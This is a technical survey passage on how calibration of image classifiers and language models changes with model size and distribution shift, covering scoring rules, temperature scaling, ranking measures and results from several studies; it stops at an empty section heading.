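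NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.7 gives an expected NLL of 0.61, and a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.76. NLL penalizes extreme errors more heavily than the Brier score does. An example whose correct class gets a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the NLL sum, but no example can add more than 2 to the Brier sum. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate NLL, and the Brier score is less sensitive than NLL to the probabilities of rare events.

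Neither measure isolates calibration. Take two perfectly calibrated models on a task with two equally common classes. One always has 90% confidence and the other always has 60%, and each predicts the two classes equally often.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE without noise | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 90% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Less accurate | 60% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The whole difference in NLL and Brier score comes from accuracy. For the Brier score, this can be seen by splitting it into uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how common the classes are, and is 0.5 here for both models. Resolution measures how far the class frequencies among examples with the same prediction differ from the overall class frequencies. It is 0.32 for the more accurate model and 0.02 for the other. Reliability is the calibration error, which is zero for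 both. Estimating reliability usually requires bins, which cause the same problems as in ECE.

Minderer and colleagues used regression to remove the effect of accuracy. They plotted NLL against classification error for all their models, fitted a straight line, and compared the residuals, which are the models' vertical distances from the line. A model with a negative residual has a better NLL than its accuracy predicts. The same procedure works for the Brier score.

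Suppose the fitted line is NLL = 0.10 + 3.5 × error. A small model has an error of 0.24 and an NLL of 0.98, and a large one has an error of 0.16 and an NLL of 0.70. The line predicts NLLs of 0.94 and 0.66, so both residuals are +0.04. The large model's NLL is 0.28 lower, and the difference in accuracy accounts for all of it.

Fitting the line requires many models, preferably from several families. In a single family of five models where error falls with each increase in size, the whole effect of size can appear in the regression as an effect of accuracy. The relationship may also differ between test sets, so each needs its own line. Even then, a residual doesn't measure calibration alone, because two models with the same accuracy can have different NLLs if one is better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

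### Temperature scaling

Some miscalibration is easy to remove, and a comparison of sizes should separate it from the rest. A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling, which adjusts these probabilities with a single number, T:

1. Set aside some labelled examples that the model did not train on.
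2. Divide every logit by T, so that class k gets the probability exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where z_k is its logit.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest NLL on these examples.
4. Use that T for all test predictions.

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. With two classes and logits of 3 and 0, confidence is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. Changing T doesn't change which class has the highest logit, so accuracy stays the same.

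Temperature scaling can reverse a comparison between models. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues' overconfident 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for the 5-layer LeNet. After temperature scaling, the ResNet had 1.3% and LeNet 2.0%. The ResNet's higher ECE therefore came almost entirely from its average confidence, which one number could correct. But its small lead after scaling is weak evidence that it is better calibrated. With the 10,000 test images and 15 bins that Guo and colleagues used, noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 1.2% if its confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

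The unscaled result measures the calibration error of the model as released, and the scaled result measures the error that remains after correcting the model's average confidence. Reporting only the unscaled result can make a poorly calibrated model look robust. Suppose a model has 70% confidence and 80% accuracy on ordinary data, and 66% confidence and 68% accuracy under shift. Its gap falls from 10 points to 2, but only because accuracy fell more than confidence, which offset most of the model's underconfidence.

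Minderer and colleagues produced this effect with label smoothing, a training method that replaces fully certain training labels with slightly uncertain ones. Before scaling, the best-calibrated networks had been trained with smoothing, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the strength of the shift. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength. If a developer used label smoothing for only some sizes in a family, the ECEs before scaling would partly reflect that choice.

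A temperature fitted on ordinary data can be wrong under shift, because the method relies on the fitting and test data coming from the same distribution. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) shows why with a simplified two-class model of networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other. Let t be the size of the logit and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) the confidence. On ordinary data the model is calibrated, so its accuracy at t is also σ(t). After the shift, its accuracy at t is σ(κt), where κ depends on how the links and features have changed.

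If κ is 0.5, predictions with t = 3 still have 95% confidence but are right only 82% of the time. Setting T = 1/κ = 2 would correct the confidence of every prediction, but κ can't be estimated from ordinary data. Estimating it requires labels from the shifted data or a good estimate of accuracy there. Bahi's method for estimating accuracy without labels halved the calibration gap on synthetic shifts but was unreliable on five real datasets. A single temperature chosen with the true labels restored calibration on all five.

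Scaling with a temperature fitted before the shift sometimes makes calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues found that, for a network that predicts clicks on online advertisements, scaling raised the median ECE across the shifted test sets from 0.097 to 0.113. Whether scaling helps can also depend on the measure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, scaling made ECE worse but NLL better under the heaviest simulated cloud.

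It helps to report results on shifted data with two temperatures, one fitted on the original data and one fitted on separate labelled examples from the new data. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of when reasoning models should withhold an answer, does this for tasks that differ from the training task. The first temperature shows what a user without new labels would get, and the second shows how much of the miscalibration a single number could fix. If a large model beats a small one with the first temperature but not with the second, its advantage is only that its average confidence suits the shifted data better.

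### Measures of ranking

The AUROC for correctness measures ranking directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random ranking gives 0.5.

ECE can improve while ranking gets worse. Here are two invented models that each make 100 predictions, half with higher confidence and half with lower:

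| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-confidence half | confidence 0.95, 50 of 50 right | confidence 0.85, 43 of 50 right |
| Lower-confidence half | confidence 0.85, 30 of 50 right | confidence 0.75, 37 of 50 right |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| AUROC for correctness | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Model B is much better calibrated, but someone who can check half of the answers by hand should choose A, because A would leave no wrong answers unchecked, while B would leave 7. Temperature scaling wouldn't help B, since with two classes it can't change the order of the confidences, and with more classes it usually changes the order very little. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that in a test on medical-style segmentation (labeling each pixel of an image), scaling raised ECE from 0.035 to 0.043 and left AUROC at 0.722.

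Another measure is accuracy at a given rejection rate, for example after discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. This is easy to interpret, but it favours accurate models. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the upper limit. If a model's overall accuracy is *a* and it keeps a share *c* of its predictions, perfect ranking by confidence gives an accuracy of *a*/*c* on those predictions, or 100% if *a* is larger than *c*.

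Suppose that rejecting a tenth of predictions raises a small model's accuracy from 80% to 86% and a large model's from 90% to 94%. The large model is still more accurate, but the small model ranks its answers better when measured by the share of the possible gain achieved. The small model could have reached at most 88.9%, so it achieved about two-thirds of its possible gain. The large model could have reached 100%, so it achieved only 40%.

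The upper limit also matters for reading results under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that the gain from rejecting the least confident 10% of satellite images fell to about zero as the simulated damage increased. But average accuracy under cloud fell from 84% to 15%, and at 15% even perfect ranking could add only 1.7 points. The area between the model's curve of accuracy against share kept and the curve for perfect ranking is a better indication of ranking quality. For random ranking, this area is −a × ln(a), where a is accuracy, or about 0.15 at 84% accuracy and 0.28 at 15%. The measured averages were 0.038 and 0.201, about 26% and 71% of the random values. This comparison is approximate because it uses average accuracies, but it suggests that the ranking did get worse.

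AUROC doesn't have this built-in dependence on accuracy, but it still isn't perfectly fair. A large model may make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be on the most ambiguous inputs, where errors are hardest to spot. One can check this by also comparing the models on the examples both get wrong.

If the costs of errors and rejections are known, total cost is more informative than any of these measures. Minderer and colleagues compared two vision transformers, the larger of which had 7.6 points less classification error but 0.7 points more ECE. The larger model had a lower total cost at every rejection rate and error cost they tried, so it is the better choice for this use. At a fixed rejection rate, only accuracy and the ranking of predictions by confidence affect the cost. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the importance of ECE, although they present it as a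 contest between accuracy and calibration.

### What to report

A reported ECE should come with the number of bins, how the experimenter chose their edges, and the number of predictions in each test set. It also helps to report the ECE that noise alone would produce. An experimenter can estimate this by keeping the model's confidences, marking each prediction as right at random with a probability equal to its confidence, and computing the ECE. The average over many repetitions is the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. This baseline varies by model and test set, so large and small models need separate ones.

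Differences between model sizes need confidence intervals. For accuracy, NLL and the Brier score, one can resample the test examples many times, using the same examples for both models, and record the difference each time. Resampling is less suitable for ordinary ECE, because each resample adds noise and pushes the estimate up. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides an interval for the version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

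Comparing calibration also requires large enough samples. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Many shifted test sets are too small to show a modest difference in calibration between two model sizes. An evaluation should report at least one proper score, NLL or the Brier score, alongside ECE. If there are enough models to fit a line, it should also regress that score on accuracy and report the residuals.

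## Calibration under shift in fine-tuned classifiers of increasing size

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families. They found that larger pretrained image classifiers tend to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary test images but better calibrated under distribution shift. The advantage under shift seems to depend on pretraining, because a 2025 study of networks trained from scratch found that calibration got worse with size.

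### The reversal under shift

Minderer and colleagues tested each model on 79 sets of images. One set was ordinary ImageNet photographs, and 75 were corrupted versions of them, with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The other three were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the last of which contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet's classes. Every model except CLIP had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest model, a widened ResNet from the BiT family, had 937 million parameters.

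Most of the main families had only three to five variants. Minderer and colleagues ordered these by approximate pretraining compute instead of parameter count, so "larger" in their results roughly means "took more compute to pretrain". They explain this choice with two vision transformers, B/32 and B/16. B/16 has slightly fewer parameters than B/32 (87 million against 88 million), but it cuts images into smaller squares, needs more computation and is more accurate.

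They compared the models with and without temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on ordinary images. After scaling, the larger models in most families had lower classification error but higher ECE on ordinary images. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, a family pretrained on social media images with hashtags as labels, in which larger models had lower error and lower ECE. As the corruption got stronger, classification error and ECE both rose more slowly for the larger models, and the trend in ECE reversed for most families. ECE changed much less than classification error.

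These results are compatible because miscalibration has different causes on ordinary and shifted images. On ordinary images, temperature scaling has already corrected the average confidence, and the remaining error is small. Under shift, accuracy falls more than confidence does, so the gap between them can't grow as large in a model that loses less accuracy.

In an invented example, confidence falls by two-thirds as much as accuracy in both models:

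| | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary confidence | Gap | Shifted accuracy | Shifted confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80% | 81% | 1 point | 41% | 55% | 14 points |
| Large model | 88% | 90% | 2 points | 61% | 72% | 11 points |

The large model has a bigger gap between confidence and accuracy than the small model before the shift, but a smaller one under shift. This advantage comes entirely from losing less accuracy, since the large model is no better than the small one at lowering its confidence when its accuracy falls.

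The real models may behave in a similar way. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for every combination of model and test set, and found a strong positive correlation within each family. For some families, a simple power law fits well:

ECE ≈ a × (classification error)^k,

where a and k are constants for the family. If all sizes in a family followed one such curve exactly, a larger model would be better calibrated under shift only because it makes fewer errors there. The curve can't be exact at the low-error end, where the larger models have less classification error but more ECE. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit of size for calibration under shift is the benefit for accuracy, measured a second time.

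(Sampling noise doesn't explain the trend on ordinary images, because it favours the more accurate models.)

### Differences between families

Within most families, choosing a size means trading accuracy against calibration on ordinary images. Each family therefore has its own Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other member is better on one measure without being worse on the other. At any given accuracy, the vision transformers were better calibrated than the BiT models, and no size of BiT model reached the vision transformers' frontier. The BiT models were in turn better than SimCLR, a family of ResNets pretrained without labels.

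The families also kept largely the same order on the shifted sets. Models on the overall frontier for ordinary ImageNet stayed on it for the natural shifts. For someone choosing a classifier of this generation, family would have been a better guide to calibration than size.

The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences between families either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on three collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives their ECE on ordinary images after temperature scaling:

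| Pretraining collection | Images | BiT-R50x1 (26 million parameters) | BiT-R101x3 (388 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

The smaller model's ECE barely changes, although the largest collection has about 230 times as many images as the smallest (Minderer and colleagues call it a 300-fold increase). The larger model's ECE varies more but doesn't consistently rise or fall. The larger model is worse calibrated with every collection, so the effect of size on calibration for ordinary images isn't just due to larger models getting more data.

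The large BiT model's higher calibration error may be an effect of training compute, though. When Minderer and colleagues pretrained BiT-R101x3 for longer, its classification error fell from 23.2% to 17.6% and its ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028. The large BiT model likewise has a lower classification error and a higher ECE than the small one. Perhaps calibration on ordinary images gets slightly worse whenever a network fits its data more closely, whether it is larger or trained for longer.

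The null result for pretraining data also applies only to ordinary images. Tran and colleagues included shifted images in their averages and found that models pretrained on JFT were consistently better calibrated than models pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major cause of the differences between families, because the two best-calibrated families, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions. But BiT and SimCLR both use ResNets and have different frontiers, so the training method must matter too.

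Later evidence on architecture is mixed. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) compared a vision transformer with a ResNet on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at eleven levels of brightness. The transformer was better calibrated at every level by one measure, but by another the better model varied with the level. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four sets of medical images.

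### Choosing between the more accurate and the better-calibrated model

A larger, more accurate model can be the better choice even when a smaller one is better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT-R152x4, with 937 million parameters, and BiT-R50x1, with 26 million. The larger model's classification error was about 8 percentage points lower, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. Each model could abstain on its least confident predictions, with one fixed penalty for abstaining and another for a wrong answer. The larger model had the lower total penalty at abstention rates up to 70%, whatever the ratio of the two penalties.

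As with the two vision transformers compared earlier, only accuracy and ranking matter at a fixed abstention rate. Suppose the small model gets 240 of 1,000 images wrong and the large one 160, and each abstains on 200. If abstaining removes half of the large model's errors, 80 remain. The small model would have to remove 160 of its 240 errors, or two-thirds, to match that. A small advantage in ECE doesn't imply such a large advantage in ranking. At abstention rates above 70%, each model answers only the images it is most confident about. Both probably make few errors on these images, so a slight difference in ranking can determine which model makes fewer.

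The same held for nearly all the other pairs. One pair compared models from different families, a vision transformer and a ResNeXt-WSL model. The vision transformer's ECE was 3 points lower but its classification error was 3 points higher, and the ResNeXt-WSL model usually cost less.

Calibration affects the cost directly when a user sets a confidence threshold instead of a fixed abstention rate. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as an abstention, the user should accept only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right. Suppose an overconfident model gives 92% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time. The user will accept these answers, and each will cost twice as much as an abstention on average. The BiT result is therefore a good reason to prefer the larger model when human reviewers can take a fixed share of cases, but a weaker one when the user relies on the stated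 probabilities.

### Plex's three sizes of image and text models

Tran and colleagues tested image and text models of different sizes. Their Plex models are pretrained transformers with two additions meant to improve how they handle uncertainty. The first is BatchEnsemble, which imitates an ensemble using several members that share most of their weights. The second is a different final layer, which for text lowers confidence on inputs far from the training data. The image models have about 22, 87 and 325 million parameters, and the text models about 77, 250 and 880 million. Tran and colleagues also tested models without the additions for comparison.

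Their main result is that a reliability score rises with model size for both images and text. The score is the unweighted average of 139 measurements for images and 54 for text, each rescaled from 0 to 100 so that higher is better. The measurements include accuracy, ECE, NLL, the detection of unknown classes and, for images, learning from a few examples.

This score is weak evidence about calibration. Halving an ECE of 2.5% raises one measurement by 1.25 points and the image score by less than 0.01. A 10-point gain in accuracy on a single dataset raises the image score eight times as much. Rescaling NLL this way is also questionable because it treats a uniform guess as the worst result. With two classes, a uniform guess has an NLL of 0.69, but a prediction that gives the correct class a probability of 1% has an NLL of 4.6.

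Tran and colleagues' analysis suggests that calibration behaves differently from the rest of the score. All of the measurements except ECE and the AUROC for correctness correlated closely with the model's loss on held-out pretraining data.

#### Calibration error

The separate results for ECE are more useful. For the image models, average ECE fell with each increase in size, from small to middle to large. On the three in-distribution sets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ECE was generally below 2.5%, and the trend is the opposite of what Minderer and colleagues found for ordinary images. The differences are small, and Tran and colleagues did not recalibrate the models' probabilities before evaluating them, so the trend may reflect differences in average confidence.

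Their out-of-distribution average covers six sets, but two, CIFAR-10H and ImageNet ReaL-H, contain the original test images with new labels that record disagreement between people. A third of the average therefore involves no change in the images. Minderer and colleagues also used the other four sets, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence about other kinds of shift.

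Plex's additions reduced the image models' ECE by about half in-distribution and by about 3 points out of distribution. They reduced the text models' ECE by about 3 points both in-distribution and out of distribution. The 250-million-parameter text model with the additions was better calibrated on average than the 880-million-parameter model without them. Tran and colleagues found no consistent effect of size on calibration under subpopulation shift in text.

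Size also made little difference to calibration when the image models had only a few labelled examples of each class. A larger model probably won't improve calibration for a classifier fitted to 25 examples per class.

#### Ranking and unknown classes

Tran and colleagues also report the AUROC for correctness, which they call calibration AUROC. Some of the results for Plex on in-distribution data are:

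| Test set | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 93.6% | 93.6% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet (images) | 86.7% | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 76.4% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| Toxic comments | 90.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% |

The largest model was the best at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones on four of the six datasets tested, but on CIFAR-10 its AUROC was the lowest of the three by 4.4 points. This may be partly noise. The model classified over 99% of the 10,000 images correctly, and having fewer than 100 errors could give the AUROC a standard error of 2 or 3 points. Those errors may also be on unusually ambiguous images.

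Tran and colleagues also measured selective prediction under shift for text. In this test, the model passes its least confident answers to a perfect human reviewer, and a higher score means better combined performance of model and reviewer. The score depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

| Shifted test | Plain small | Plain middle | Plain large | Plex small | Plex middle | Plex large |
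|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, new kinds of text | 0.953 | 0.959 | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.973 | 0.987 |
| HANS, sentences designed to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap | 0.747 | 0.811 | 0.875 | 0.677 | 0.871 | 0.876 |
| NaLUE, rare requests to a virtual assistant | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.835 | 0.840 | 0.856 | 0.835 |
| Comments on news sites | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.863 |

On HANS, size helps a lot, but the medium model with Plex's additions comes within 0.004 of the large model without them. On the rare requests in NaLUE, the models without the additions get worse with size, so someone who tested size only on NaLUE would have concluded that larger models are worse in general. The additions lower the small model's score on all four tests, so someone who tested them only on that model would have rejected them.

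Larger models detected unknown classes better in images, but not always in text. When Tran and colleagues mixed scene photographs from Places365 into ImageNet's test set, the AUROC for telling the two apart by confidence was 0.773 for the small Plex model, 0.801 for the middle one and 0.831 for the large one. For unsupported requests that resemble the supported ones in NaLUE, a text dataset, the plain models' AUROC fell slightly with size, from 0.710 to 0.706 to 0.692, while Plex's rose from 0.689 to 0.716 to 0.781.

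Three sizes are too few to establish the shape of any of these trends. The image series kept the pretraining data fixed, but compute grew about fourfold with each step in size.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work confirms that pretrained image classifiers perform better under shift, but it doesn't support the claim that larger classifiers are generally better calibrated under shift. The most direct test of size is in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new X-ray scanners, tissue-staining procedures and wildlife camera locations. Some classifiers started from random weights, and others from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2.

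Among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. A "Base"-size vision transformer was much better calibrated when it started from DINOv2's weights than when it was trained from scratch, and Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from pretraining rather than size.

This result looks like the reverse of Minderer and colleagues' finding under shift, but both could have the same explanation. If larger models are better calibrated under shift mainly because they lose less accuracy, that advantage should disappear when extra size doesn't improve accuracy. Li and colleagues found almost no gain in accuracy under shift from larger ResNets trained from scratch. Without that gain, a larger network may only fit its training data more closely and become overconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

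Their size comparison is also confounded by architecture, because the six networks trained from scratch were two ResNets, an EfficientNet, a MobileNet, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Vision transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks to train well from scratch, which could make the larger end of the comparison look worse.

Roschewitz and colleagues reduced ECE under shift at every model size with a change to temperature scaling that takes little extra compute. To the examples used to fit the temperature, they added unrelated photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary examples. They labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class, which raises the fitted temperature and lowers confidence. On several datasets, the change also increased ECE on ordinary data.

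#### Underconfident models

Hekler and colleagues also found that three recent image classifiers, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. They compared these models with an older vision transformer, a Swin Transformer and a ResNet. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, and the older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the older vision transformer's to 0.021, so most of ConvNeXt's miscalibration came from its confidence being too low overall.

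On ImageNet-V2, temperature scaling lowered ECE by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and raised it by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The newer models improved because they started out underconfident, which temperature scaling corrects. On ImageNet-C, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the strongest.

Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study trained with label smoothing. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy for each model size, on both ordinary and shifted data, would show whether underconfidence explains an apparent advantage.

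#### Pretraining domain

In *Beyond Accuracy*, the choice of pretraining images affected calibration under shift far more than any difference in model size described so far. The study trained simple classifiers on top of 16 fixed image encoders, including some pretrained on satellite or aerial images and others on general photographs. On two datasets of ordinary colour images taken from above, the two groups had almost the same ECE on clear images (0.023 and 0.024). Under heavy simulated cloud, ECE rose to 0.44 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.25 for the others.

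The models' calibration rankings on clear images also became a poor guide to their rankings on damaged images as the damage increased. This conflicts with Minderer and colleagues' expectation that good calibration on ordinary data will generally carry over to unexpected shifts. One possible reason is that the model families they studied differed greatly in calibration on ordinary data, whereas these encoders were nearly tied on clear images.

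*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures accuracy and ECE on four shifted versions of ImageNet, but it compares tuning and recalibration methods, not model sizes. The evidence that larger classifiers are better calibrated under shift therefore still comes mainly from the 2021 and 2022 studies, whose models all had fewer than a billion parameters.

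## Calibration of large language models of increasing size

Larger language models usually have a lower calibration error than smaller ones in the same family. The most detailed recent measurements suggest that this is mainly because accuracy rises with size while stated confidence stays about the same. Little of the evidence involves a real distribution shift, and the studies that do test one compare models from different families or with different architectures.

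### Kinds of confidence

An image classifier gives each class a probability, so its confidence is clearly defined. A language model has several kinds of confidence, which can differ for the same answer.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability of its answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This depends on wording as well as belief. If a model is certain that the capital of France is Paris but is equally likely to write "Paris" or "It's Paris", neither answer can have a probability above 0.5. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model only has to choose a letter, and each letter has a probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) also used a measure called P(True), which is the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being true when it is shown that answer.

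A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, such as "90%". This is the only kind of confidence available to someone who sees just the model's text. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) and *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) both measured it.

Other methods need more access or more computation. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) relies largely on sampling several answers to a question and measuring how well they agree. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) uses probes, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies whole passages of generated text, where there is no single right answer.

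A trend with model size in one kind of confidence need not hold for another. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that whether stated confidence or token probability looks better can depend on how one compares them, even for the same answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how well several kinds of confidence hold up under variations in language. Their robustness improved mildly with model size, but often inconsistently across methods and models. Earlier studies repeatedly found that larger models were better calibrated, possibly because many of those studies looked at only one kind of confidence.

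Calibration also depends on what the confidence refers to. Language models usually sample their answers, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish confidence in one response from confidence that the model can solve the question. If the model succeeds in 60% of attempts, its ideal confidence that it can solve the question is 0.6. Scoring confidence against single responses with the Brier score would favour a model that succeeds in 90% of attempts over one that succeeds in 60%, even if each model's confidence exactly matched its success rate.

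Outsiders rarely know what a language model's pretraining data contained, so in most of these studies a shift means that the test questions differ from those the researchers used to train or adjust the model's confidence.

| Study | Confidence measured | Parameters | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Stated in numbers | 0.5 to 14 billion | None in the main results |
| Ou and colleagues | Mostly agreement between sampled answers | 1 to 4 billion in the size comparison | None |
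| Hager and colleagues | Probes on internal activations | 8 to 14 billion | From easy questions to hard ones |
| Cao and colleagues | Entropy of generated text | 0.5 to 72 billion | From human text to the model's own text |
| Finlay and colleagues | Stated in numbers | 7 and 30 billion | From mathematics to science and general knowledge |

### Rising accuracy at a fixed level of confidence

Shen asked eleven models from three families to answer multiple-choice questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions make some wrong answers tempting. Accuracy rose with size in every family, and ECE generally fell. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family:

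| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

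The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. If a small model and a larger one both always state a confidence of 0.9, but the small model is right 60% of the time and the larger one 80%, the calibration gap falls from 0.3 to 0.1 with size. However, the larger model's stated confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

We can estimate a model's average confidence from the table by adding its ECE to its accuracy. The sum equals average confidence if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence. For the Qwen2.5 models, it is always between 0.83 and 0.98 and is nearly the same on both tests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it is 0.92 on ARC and 0.90 on TruthfulQA, although accuracy is 19 points lower on TruthfulQA. ECE rises with size only between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on ARC, because accuracy goes up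 by 8.5 points but average confidence goes up by about 10.

The same arithmetic applies to leading models on hard factual tests. Hager and colleagues mention that the accuracy of leading models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year. If stated confidence had stayed at 90%, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have fallen from more than 80 percentage points to less than 30. A large fall in calibration error on such a test is therefore weak evidence that models have become better at judging what they know, unless their average confidence also changed.

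The larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat better at ranking. Their AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.63 or more, which is still poor. The other families don't show a consistent trend. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the ARC questions right, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely better than chance.

A model can state nearly the same confidence for every answer and still have information about which answers are likely to be correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activations contain a well-calibrated signal of accuracy. Stated confidence lies along a nearly perpendicular direction in the same activations, so it depends little on that signal. Larger models might have a better internal signal without stating better-calibrated confidences.

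#### Recalibrating on each task

Shen also fitted a separate temperature for each model and test. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. These turn a stated confidence of 0.9 into 0.91 and 0.56, respectively. Fitting the temperature on ARC would therefore correct almost none of the model's overconfidence on questions like TruthfulQA's. Shen found that confidence thresholds for handing questions to a human don't transfer between the tests either.

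Temperature scaling can't calibrate the smallest models. Because a stated confidence is one number rather than a set of class probabilities, raising the temperature moves it towards 0.5 but never past it. If a model always states more than 0.5 and is right 22.4% of the time, its ECE must stay above 0.276. The smallest Qwen2.5 model reached 0.283 on TruthfulQA, and eight of the 22 combinations of model and test ended close to their limits. A comparison of sizes after temperature scaling would therefore be unfair to models with less than 50% accuracy.

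Platt scaling avoids the problem by fitting a second number that can shift all the confidences up or down. With Platt scaling, the smallest Qwen2.5 model had an ECE of 0.022 on ARC and 0.060 on TruthfulQA, and the largest had 0.033 and 0.071. The larger model no longer had an advantage, which supports Shen's view that the advantage came from average confidence. But the small model's confidences barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so Platt scaling probably gave nearly every answer a confidence close to the model's average accuracy, which would be well calibrated but as uninformative as predicting the base rate.

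The larger models were still more useful. Shen used 200 labelled questions per test to look for a confidence threshold above which a model's error rate would, with 95% confidence, be at most 20%. Only the two largest Qwen2.5 models had such a threshold on ARC, and only the largest had one on TruthfulQA. On ARC, the largest model could answer 99.8% of the questions, with 8.1% of those answers wrong. Filtering by confidence was hardly needed there because the model's accuracy already met the target. On TruthfulQA, it could answer only 43.6% of the questions, with 14.2% of those answers wrong. The guarantee assumes that later questions come from the same source as the 200 labelled ones, so it doesn't cover distribution shift.

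(Anyone repeating this comparison should check the order of the answers. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing. Without that step, the results would have partly measured how strongly each size of model prefers the first option.)

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

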